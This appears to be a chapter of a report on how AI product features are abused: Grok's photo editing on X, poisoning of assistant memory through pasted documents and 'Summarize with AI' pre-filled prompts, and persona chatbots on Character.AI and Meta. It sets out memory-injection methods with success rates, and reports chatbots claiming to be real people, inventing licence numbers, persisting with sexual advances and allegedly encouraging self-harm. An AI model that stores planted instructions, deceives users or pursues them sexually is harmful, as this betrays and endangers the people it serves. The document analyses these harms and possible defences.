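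Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Its public account on X answers people who mention it in a post. A user could write an instruction under someone else's photo, and the account would publish an altered version as a reply, where that person's followers could see it. According to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025, which Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes as one-click editing.

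On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Musk's post showed a vast audience what the function could do, which made the affordance easier to perceive. However, the new feature had appeared only two days earlier, so the figures can't separate its effect from that of the publicity.

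In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies that called Grok came from someone other than the original poster. This figure includes people who only asked Grok a question, which is a normal use, but at least a quarter of all the mentions requested images. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users replied with demands for sexualised or degrading versions of the same photos, and Grok produced them using the same function the teenagers had used.

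Several groups tried to measure the scale, and they counted different things.

| Who | What they examined | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; people reviewed a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted in nine days |
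| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group | A random 20,000 of about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted sorting, which counted underwear, swimwear and sexual positions | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including some 23,000 images of children |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | A Google model described each image; a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
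| Copyleaks, an AI detection company | Images it observed on 31 December | A count that the company called conservative | About one non-consensual sexualised image a minute |

The first estimate is more cautious because it covers only women. The second uses a broader definition and covers a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the underlying count of 12,995 sexualised images in the sample of 20,000, which is enough for a reliable percentage. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so even if the researchers classified every image correctly, chance could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

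Neither total counts only non-consensual images, because some users presumably asked for swimwear pictures of themselves or of invented people. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks did try to count non-consensual images and found one a minute, or 1,440 a day. The newspaper's estimate averages 200,000 sexualised images a day, but Copyleaks counted only what it observed on the day the surge began, so its figure can't serve as a total. The exact number of victims is unknown, but the abuse was clearly widespread. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in 6% of the images, which suggests that most of the people shown were not famous.

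### What X changed

X first emphasised its users' responsibility. TechSpot (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that the Grok account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" had been identified and fixes were under way. News reports treated the post as an admission, but a chatbot's statements are weak evidence of what its maker knows or has decided.

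On 8 January, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it stopped everyone from using the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, said people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

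Some older images stayed online after new ones were blocked. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After X removed a post, people could still open the image at its direct address.

Authorities in countries including Britain, India, Malaysia and France opened investigations. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, began a formal investigation on 12 January and continued it after X announced its new limits. In February, Ofcom said that British online safety law only partly covers AI chatbots. Digital Policy Alert records Ofcom's conclusion that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where the images spread, but not xAI, which made the image generator. Ofcom also announced an audit in which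 its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts.

In its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, Ofcom says it has since narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, so that it can finish sooner. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke those duties, it will issue provisional findings and let the company respond.

### The EU ban on "nudification"

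The European Union went further and banned a type of product. "Nudification" apps turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude, and in May 2026 lawmakers agreed to prohibit AI systems that do this without consent. The agreement followed what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok. The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, began to apply on 2 December.

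The new AI Act ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system's purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks the law if its system was built for something else but makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks adequate safeguards. The features users see count towards that judgement, along with the system's design and training.

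The second condition matters most for innocuous features, because a general image editor can violate it even though nobody built it for nudity. According to the explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards could include filters, trained refusals, usage restrictions, and ways to detect and report abuse. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Users break the law only if they set out to make the prohibited material.

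The ban leaves out much of what happened on X. It doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, which usually includes ordinary bikini pictures. Some of Grok's images were more explicit, and other laws may apply to the rest. But a company could comply with this ban and still let strangers generate a picture of a woman in a bikini under her own post.

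Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. But on the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge a law. The ban may have more effect on companies whose image editors have other uses, since they have more to lose from a fine than sites that exist to produce nudes.

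### What the remedies cost

Checking the content as well as the task would have stopped many of Tay's echoes and blocked few legitimate requests, because few people need a company's chatbot to repeat a slur in public. The AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested at the time that Microsoft could have blocked certain terms. In translation, a strict filter would block more legitimate requests, including those from people who receive threats and from journalists, historians and moderators who have to read material they find repellent. A company could reduce this problem by translating such texts faithfully while refusing to polish or extend them. The filter would still be of little use to the car dealership, and on X it would have had to recognise a lack of consent in pictures that often looked ordinary.

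Limiting the audience makes a product less useful for humiliating people. People would have had little reason to type slurs to Tay if nobody else could see its replies. Azhar also suggested having people review Tay's posts for the first few days, which would have slowed its answers. But a private reply can still be shared as a screenshot, and an altered photo can be used for blackmail without appearing in public. The Grok app shows how much abuse can continue when the audience is limited. X instead limited the number of users by charging for image creation. This excluded people who wanted harmless pictures but couldn't pay, and anyone willing to pay could still abuse the function.

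Requiring consent addresses the harm in the Grok case more directly. X could have let only the author of a post use Grok to edit the photos in it, unless the author chose to allow others. Someone editing their own photo to see themselves as a ballerina would have noticed no difference. But the author isn't always the person in the photo, and an abuser could save the picture and post it from another account. To prevent that, X would need to match faces with identities, which would mean collecting sensitive data from everyone to protect some of them. Even then, a controlling partner who has the victim's phone might be able to consent in the victim's name.

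Requiring consent for every edit would also block political satire and prevent families from restoring a photo of a grandparent who has died. The EU avoids most of these problems by requiring consent only for intimate material. Clothing retailers can still offer virtual try-ons, and doctors can still use medical images, in some emergencies even when the patient can't consent. But this narrower rule doesn't cover the bikini pictures. Chatbots that speak as real people raise a similar question about whose permission a company needs.

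Removing a function works best when few people would miss it. Few would have missed Tay's "repeat after me" function or the dealership chatbot's ability to agree to prices. Translation is too useful to remove. Image editing falls somewhere in between. X tried to remove only the harmful part by blocking revealing clothes, but then had to argue over whether swimsuits and leotards counted. It could instead have kept the editor but disabled it in replies to other people's photos. A user who wanted to put a party hat on a friend would then have had to save the photo first. An abuser could have done the same, but the edited image would no longer have appeared automatically beneath the victim's post, from an account with Grok's reach.

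## Features that remember

Abuse of an assistant's memory is harder to spot than Tay's posts or Grok's altered photos, which anyone could see within minutes. Its effect may come weeks later, in a conversation where nothing looks wrong.

### How assistant memory works

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two memory settings in ChatGPT. *Saved memories* stores details such as a name or a dietary preference. *Chat history* lets the assistant use past conversations, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion for lunch. Assistants can also store standing instructions, such as a rule to reply formally.

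The simplest way to get an AI product to remember something is to ask it to. ChatGPT's saved memories at first depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which uses the chat history to select what to keep.

Most memories are now saved without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no direct command from the user behind 96% of the ChatGPT memories it examined, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) traced only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates to one. Even a passing remark can be saved. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made one during a chat about something else, such as organising a garage. The five models' notes mentioned its subject in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made the remark. The effect on later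 answers was much smaller, and was clear for only one model.

Text that somebody else wrote can also cause an assistant to save something to memory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with invented users, each with 83 personal details. Some of these users mentioned the details in ordinary chats. Others pasted in an email or document containing the details and words such as "remember", then asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 40% of the details from the ordinary chats and 65% from the pasted text. For Claude, the figures were 31% and 47%. The pasted text needn't be malicious, since plenty of ordinary emails ask the recipient to remember something.

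The software returns stored text to the model when a new conversation begins or the user makes a new request. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs, in which the software inserts every memory, inserts those closest in meaning to the request, or has a second model choose. By then the original email or web page is usually gone, and the model sees only a short statement about the user. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how condensing conversations into memories can turn hearsay into confident statements of fact.

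### One contact, many conversations

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely suggests the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but an assistant that saved the instruction as a preference could forward every later invoice too.

The sender needs to reach the assistant only once and doesn't have to know when the user will next send an invoice. Deleting the email won't remove the memory, and the user has little reason to connect a misdirected invoice with an email from the month before. Someone who shares the account, such as a controlling partner, can plant a memory by typing it.

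### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories, a practice it named *AI Recommendation Poisoning*. The companies used buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the expected request to summarize the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

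Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI services that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the report's introduction) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Some also tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. One of the prompts involved a security vendor. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) wrongly gives the figure as more than 50 companies.

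Every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. The companies didn't need much skill, because a free software package and website plugins could add the buttons for them. Promoters advertised these tools as a way to get cited more often in AI answers, so a marketing department may have seen them as ordinary search optimisation. Microsoft compares the practice to adware because it keeps promoting a brand to people who never knowingly agreed to it.

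Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or how many recommendations changed. In a demonstration, an assistant did store a fictional website in its memories as a trusted source. But Microsoft says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The report's story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a biased recommendation is imaginary. Microsoft also counted only links found in email, so the count doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web.

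### Two harmless features

Links that pre-fill a prompt are useful. A teacher, for example, can send a class a link that opens an assistant with an exercise ready to start. But if the assistant also has memory, a company can use such a link to get a biased prompt into that memory with one click from the user. Without memory, the prompt would affect only the current conversation, and without pre-filled links, the company would have to get users to paste the prompt in or get the assistant to obey hidden text.

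The combination also weakens defences that separate the user's instructions from outside content. A pre-filled prompt appears in the box where users type, so it is reasonable for the assistant to treat it as the user's own words. Users can see the prompt, but someone who expects a summary may not read it, and Microsoft says the prompts run automatically after the click.

This is a misuse case in Dashti and Radomirović's sense, because it includes two wanted use cases: opening a prepared prompt and saving what the user asks the assistant to save. The same attack also works with pen and paper. A supplier could slip an unsigned note into a manager's out-tray, asking the secretary to summarise a brochure and add the supplier to the approved list.

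Unlike the secretary, the software can detect where the request came from. It could wait for the user to press "send", or block memory writes from any pre-filled prompt that the user hasn't edited. Few people would miss the ability to change an assistant's memory through a link.

### How long planted memories last

Researchers were planting memories in AI products well before the buttons appeared. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that documents and web pages could get ChatGPT to save false facts about its user. *AgentPoison*, from the same year, tampered with the memories of AI agents, but Pulipaka and colleagues point out that it assumed the attacker had direct access to the stored data. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) covers planted memories in Google's Gemini and rates the financial impact of the resulting disinformation as negligible. That seems too low, since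 its example of a planted memory is an instruction to promote investment in a Kickstarter project.

More recently, Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage. They put instructions to save a false memory in documents and checked whether six models saved it. When the models controlled their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences and beliefs in 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 99.8%. Memories meant to change how an agent used its tools were harder to plant, with rates from 6.5% for Claude to 97% for GPT-5.4. They then placed false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations.

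| Test | Related topic | Unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: software retrieved the planted memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: a retrieved memory changed the model's behaviour | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent task: software retrieved the planted memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent task: a retrieved memory changed the model's behaviour | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A planted memory therefore affects many later conversations on its own subject but few others. This limit offers little protection against the buttons, because a company that sells accounting software only needs the assistant to favour it when somebody asks about accounting software. Commercial manipulation was also among the easiest goals to plant.

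These rates don't show how well the buttons worked. The researchers had refined their instructions through repeated trials. A cruder attack, which added a fake user review to the document, succeeded less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models and almost never on Claude. But unlike either attack, the buttons put their request in the user's own message box. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each site. They had chosen these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the test confirms that the live products were vulnerable but doesn't give a general success rate.

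Yang and colleagues followed planted text for longer, using five memory systems and sequences of up to 60 tasks. When the sequences mixed different kinds of work, the effect faded in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, which keeps a core memory in every session, the planted text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later.

A fuller memory gave some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and the highest rate for any system was 5.3% of later tasks. The system with the highest rate still carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of the sequences, because a small chance on each task adds up over a sequence. Another benchmark, *MemPoison* (2026), found corruption rates of 39% to 44% even with 500 records in memory. The benchmarks use different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but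 neither suggests that a full memory is enough protection.

Planted text can also spread. If an agent acts on a planted instruction, the software may save a record of the agent's action, creating a second memory with the same content. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not remove the planted text.

### Can users find a planted memory?

Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant remembers and delete anything suspicious. This only works if the list of memories is complete, and Jarin and colleagues found that it often isn't. After ordinary chats, they asked the assistants about 83 specific details. The answers revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of these details than the visible lists did. Gemini and Copilot listed none of them.

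Deletion was unreliable too. The researchers deleted all memories and chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still revealed some of the deleted information, with average rates from 2% for Claude to 18% for ChatGPT. OpenAI tells users that deletion can take time and that they may have to remove the same information from saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. The study used only two invented users on free accounts. It looked at details those users had supplied themselves, so a planted memory might be easier or harder to find.

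People may never check what an assistant has stored about them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students. One had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Others thought an assistant remembered things only within a single conversation, so they would have no reason to look for an entry from last month.

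No published study seems to have measured how many people notice or remove an entry planted in their memory list. The closest comparison is the passkey experiment, whose participants needed help to secure an account even though they knew it had an intruder. Someone with a planted memory has had no such warning, and the entry may look like a preference they could have expressed, such as trusting a certain website for health advice.

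### Defences before and after the write

Asking the user to confirm each memory would catch some planted entries before they did harm. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a "review and commit" step, in which a new memory stays pending until the user approves, edits or rejects it. They also warn that more control takes more mental effort. If the software starts about 95% of memory writes, as the two ChatGPT studies suggest, people would be asked often and might soon approve every memory without reading it. Confirmation is also awkward when a background process writes the memory after the conversation has ended.

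Recording where each memory came from would make the list easier to judge. The memory "Trusts this site for health advice" looks harmless, but a note that it was "saved from a link on this site" would give the user a reason to delete it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) argues that software also needs such records to detect memories that came from outside content. The record has to show when a prompt was pre-filled, or it will name the user as the source. ChatGPT now lets people see which memories or past chats it used for a personalised reply, though VentureBeat reports that OpenAI admits this may not show every factor. That may help someone trace a strange recommendation, but only after they notice it is strange.

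Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do damage, but it doesn't stop a user from following a planted recommendation the next day. A blanket time limit would also erase the record of a user's nut allergy. Letting the software forget whatever seems unimportant is riskier still. A different paper with the same main title, *MemPoison* (2026), found that planted entries survived up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, partly because an attacker can make an entry look important. A fixed time limit only for memories that came from outside content would apply however important an entry looked, and it would preserve the allergy record.

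Developers can also train or instruct the model to ignore requests in outside documents to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues found that optimised instructions cut the rate of false preferences and beliefs on Kimi-K2.6 from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when they adapted the attack to the new instructions. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a simpler warning held up better on Kimi, at about 3%, but left DeepSeek's rate above 50%. These defences would do little against a pre-filled link if the software presents the link's text as the user's own.

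A more dependable design would use the record of origin to decide when to ask for confirmation. The software could save ordinary preferences that the user typed, and ask only when the conversation included a document, web page or pre-filled link. Any background process would need the same record. A parent who asked the assistant to remember the dates in a school letter would answer one extra question, and someone who clicked a "Summarize with AI" button would see the company's request before it became a memory.

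## Features that adopt a persona

The same feature that lets a language school offer students a chatty French waiter also lets someone else present a chatbot as a living singer or a licensed doctor. Users may not know who wrote the persona, and some believe what it tells them about itself. A persona is still harder to overlook than a planted memory, because the user talks to it directly.

Three abuses of personas differ in whom they mainly harm. Impersonation harms the person imitated, a false claim to be qualified harms whoever relies on it, and a sexual or dependent relationship harms the user drawn into it.

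### Who writes the persona

A company that writes its own persona, as Meta did with "Big sis Billie", chooses the name, picture and standing instructions, and controls the model and its filters. It can therefore decide whether the persona may flirt, send the first message or deny being software.

Some sites let users write personas and publish them for strangers to use. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a lawsuit against the company behind the role-play site Character.AI, reports that the site's users have made more than 18 million characters. The creator names and describes the character, but the company's model writes the replies, so a one-line description can lead to thousands of claims that the creator never wrote or saw.

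A user can also set up a persona during a conversation, for example by asking a chatbot to act as a job interviewer. The user is then the only audience and knows the character is invented. Other people are usually harmed only if the user shares the replies or acts on them. Role-play can also weaken a model's safeguards against harmful answers.

### Impersonating real people

In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a chatbot on Character.AI with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006. After the family complained publicly, the company removed the chatbot and said it had broken the site's rules on impersonation, The Washington Post reported. The chatbot could distress the family even if nobody believed it was Jennifer.

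Companies that own fictional characters are better placed to object. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), another lawsuit against Character.AI, describes chatbots based on celebrities and on children's programmes such as *Bluey*. It also recounts Disney's 2025 demand that the site remove all Disney characters, which Character.AI said it did. Disney has lawyers to look for such chatbots, whereas Crecente learned about his daughter's from an automatic alert for her name.

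Meta's services had a similar problem on a larger scale. Horwitz reported in *Taken* (Reuters, August 2025) on dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez and other celebrities without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift "parody" bots. Others imitated child celebrities. The chatbots kept insisting they were the real people, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly allowed unauthorized celebrity AI chatbots on its services*.

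According to The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, Meta accepted that the chatbots broke its policies and blamed poor enforcement. It deleted about a dozen before Reuters published its story, and said it was introducing new safeguards for teenagers. Three of the chatbots, including two of Swift, had recorded more than 10 million interactions, so a reviewer who checked only the most popular chatbots might well have found them.

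### Claiming a licence

Pennsylvania's lawsuit, filed in May 2026, centres on a Character.AI character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie from many results. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired.

According to the complaint, the chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help, and it replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It said it had studied at Imperial College London and had registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

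These are allegations, and the chatbot brought up Pennsylvania only because the investigator did. But a patient who had doubts would ask much the same questions, and the answers would wrongly reassure them. Whoever wrote Emilie's description may only have wanted a character for a drama. The complaint doesn't suggest that this person wrote the licence number, which the model probably made up while playing the character.

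Other companies' chatbots behave the same way. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes tests by the news organisation Spotlight PA in which chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. The reporter used ready-made characters where possible and otherwise created a doctor by writing a description. The ready-made characters are stronger evidence of deception, because people are unlikely to mistake a doctor they have just invented for a real one.

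Character.AI has long displayed a notice that its characters' words are made up, but a user may give more weight to a character that answers "yes" to a direct question. Kentucky's complaint quotes the company's statement that characters "are good at pretending to be real" and calls it a marketing promise. The statement comes from a help page for users who wonder whether a real person is typing, so it is good evidence that the company knew some users were confused, though weak evidence of how it advertised.

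A ban on the word "doctor" in descriptions would also remove hospital dramas. A company could let characters practise medicine within a story, but have the software step out of character when a user asks about a real licence. The team would have to test many wordings of that question, since a worried patient might ask only, "Are you allowed to treat me?" Some states have chosen a broader rule. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

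### Romance and dependence

The chatbot Big sis Billie was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes its romantic chats on Facebook Messenger with Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man left cognitively impaired by a stroke. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. The AI Incident Database (2025) records that he fell on 25 March 2025 and reportedly died three days later.

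His family gave Reuters the transcripts. Reuters (2025) reports that Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real. Meta did say that Billie "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". That statement addresses impersonation, but his daughter objected to the chatbot's invitation, saying that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane."

Character.AI has faced more legal action. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots. His mother's lawsuit alleged that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders, settled in January 2026 (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Because they settled, no court decided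 whether the allegation was true.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. An unredacted version of the complaint, filed in October, alleges that in 2025 chatbots urged users, at least some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI didn't immediately respond but has said it prioritises users' safety. Google said it played no part in developing the products.

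*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour that month, after the company had added safeguards. One reporter's attempt isn't enough to show that the behaviour has stopped.

Character.AI's largest change was removing open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Kentucky alleges that children can still get around this by giving a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature the company kept available to them, includes explicit relationships and violence.

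Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block a sale. They claim that 2.1 million of the company's American accounts belong to minors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

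On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts will transfer. If it identifies those accounts by the ages users gave, it will miss children who lied about theirs. State regulators were still objecting on 3 December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The sale also makes it unclear who would have to carry out any order that Kentucky or Pennsylvania might win.

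### Who starts harmful exchanges

Researchers who study companion chatbots seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the user or the chatbot starts the trouble, largely because they collected different material.

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied more than 30,000 conversations that people had posted as screenshots in 2022 and 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar products. They used an automated moderation tool to find sexual, violent, harassing and self-harm content. About 27% of the conversations contained text that scored above their threshold. The table shows when each side's messages first crossed that threshold.

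| Content | Turn 1: user | Turn 1: chatbot | Turns 2–4: user | Turns 2–4: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

Chu, Gerard and colleagues' counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that users overwhelmingly start harmful exchanges. Users led in every category at the first turn, though only narrowly for violence, and chatbots then led in every category except self-harm. The median conversation in the sample had five turns, but the first message in a screenshot may not be the first in the conversation, so a user who looks like the instigator may have been answering an earlier message.

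Chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of users' sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. They were more cautious about self-harm, but they politely refused only about 12% of the time, and another 27% of the time they gave an incoherent answer or none. One chatbot replied "Goodbye" to a user who wrote about planning to die that night.

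These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the replies, and its labels were right for only 61% of a sample that people checked. Playing along can also be harmless. In one published example, a user claims to have murdered the character's family and the character is furious, as a story would require. Reddit users also tend to share startling exchanges more than dull ones.

*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) is a study of Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. The researchers narrowed 154,315 reviews to 35,105 negative ones and found 800 that described sexual harassment by the chatbot. In 177 of these, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. In 85, safety measures failed; one user, for example, chose the "brother" setting to avoid advances and received them anyway. Another 93 described the chatbot starting a romantic or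 sexual conversation and then offering a paid subscription to continue.

Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. The timing suggests that these features contributed, although press coverage may also have affected what people wrote. The 800 reviews are about 2% of the negative ones, and the researchers excluded very short and long reviews, so the study can't show how many users the chatbot harassed. Because the researchers looked for complaints about the chatbot, they were also unlikely to find that users start most harmful exchanges, even if they do.

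Complete conversations avoid some of these problems. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations with general-purpose models from 2023. A moderation tool flagged between 0.2% and 7% of users' opening messages as harassing or hateful, depending on the model. For messages sent after the model had replied, the range was 0.3% to 2.3%. Most of the difference between models therefore came from the users they attracted. But many of these users were testing and comparing models, and few of the flagged messages the researchers checked were aimed at the assistant. The finding may not apply to someone who chats with an AI companion every evening.

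### Parody, grief and rehearsal

A parody depends on an audience that recognises the joke. Labelling a chatbot "parody" helps, but the label loses much of its value if the chatbot insists that it is the real person, and a screenshot may leave the label out. A team could check whether the chatbot is still funny when it answers "Is this really you?" honestly, as a comic impersonator can be. A sexual chatbot of a real singer would be unacceptable even if it answered honestly, because it harms the singer whether or not anyone is fooled.

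Suppose a woman gives a chatbot her late father's letters and asks it to write to her in his style. She created the persona, only she talks to it, and she knows her father is dead. He can't consent, and her brother may find the idea upsetting, but the brother has little reason to stop a private conversation. If she published the chatbot, strangers could make their father say anything, and her brother would be in much the same position as Drew Crecente.

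A site could let people demand the removal of published chatbots that imitate a close relative. If that right extended to private chatbots, an estranged brother could use it to take away his sister's chatbot of their father, even though she valued it. Keeping the chatbot private wouldn't stop her from coming to depend on it, which might be more likely if the company charged her for new messages.

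An employee preparing to ask for a raise may want a chatbot to act as a particular boss, including the boss's impatience and unfair arguments, because a persona that always gave in politely would be useless. Blocking the names of real people would barely affect this use, since the employee can write "my boss" instead. However, the employee could also publish the persona under the boss's name, or have it write messages and send them to colleagues as the boss's own. As with the father, the company can leave the private conversation alone and put stricter checks on publishing.

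### When nobody is misusing the product

An abuse vector requires someone to use the product to harm a target. Nobody in the published account of Wongbandue's case did this. He talked to Billie, a persona Meta had created, as Meta intended people to. Calling this "abuse of a feature" would wrongly suggest that a user was to blame and that the remedy was to restrict users.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the harm would still happen if every user acted in good faith. It would in Wongbandue's case but not in Jennifer Crecente's, unless someone had used a murdered teenager's name and photo without thinking about her family. The Replika complaints also suggest a design problem, because people who asked for a friend and said "stop" still received sexual messages. We can't tell from the reviews whether the company planned this to sell subscriptions. But a company that knows about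 such complaints and keeps the feature unchanged can no longer call the harm unexpected.

Emilie is a harder case because the harm could occur without anyone misusing the feature. The author may have wanted a drama, and the patient may have wanted help. If the author had written the description to trick sick people, it would be feature abuse, but the company's model would still have produced the false licence number. The user and the company also share responsibility when a user starts an abusive exchange and a chatbot joins in. The user's part doesn't excuse a design that rarely refuses, particularly if the user is a child.

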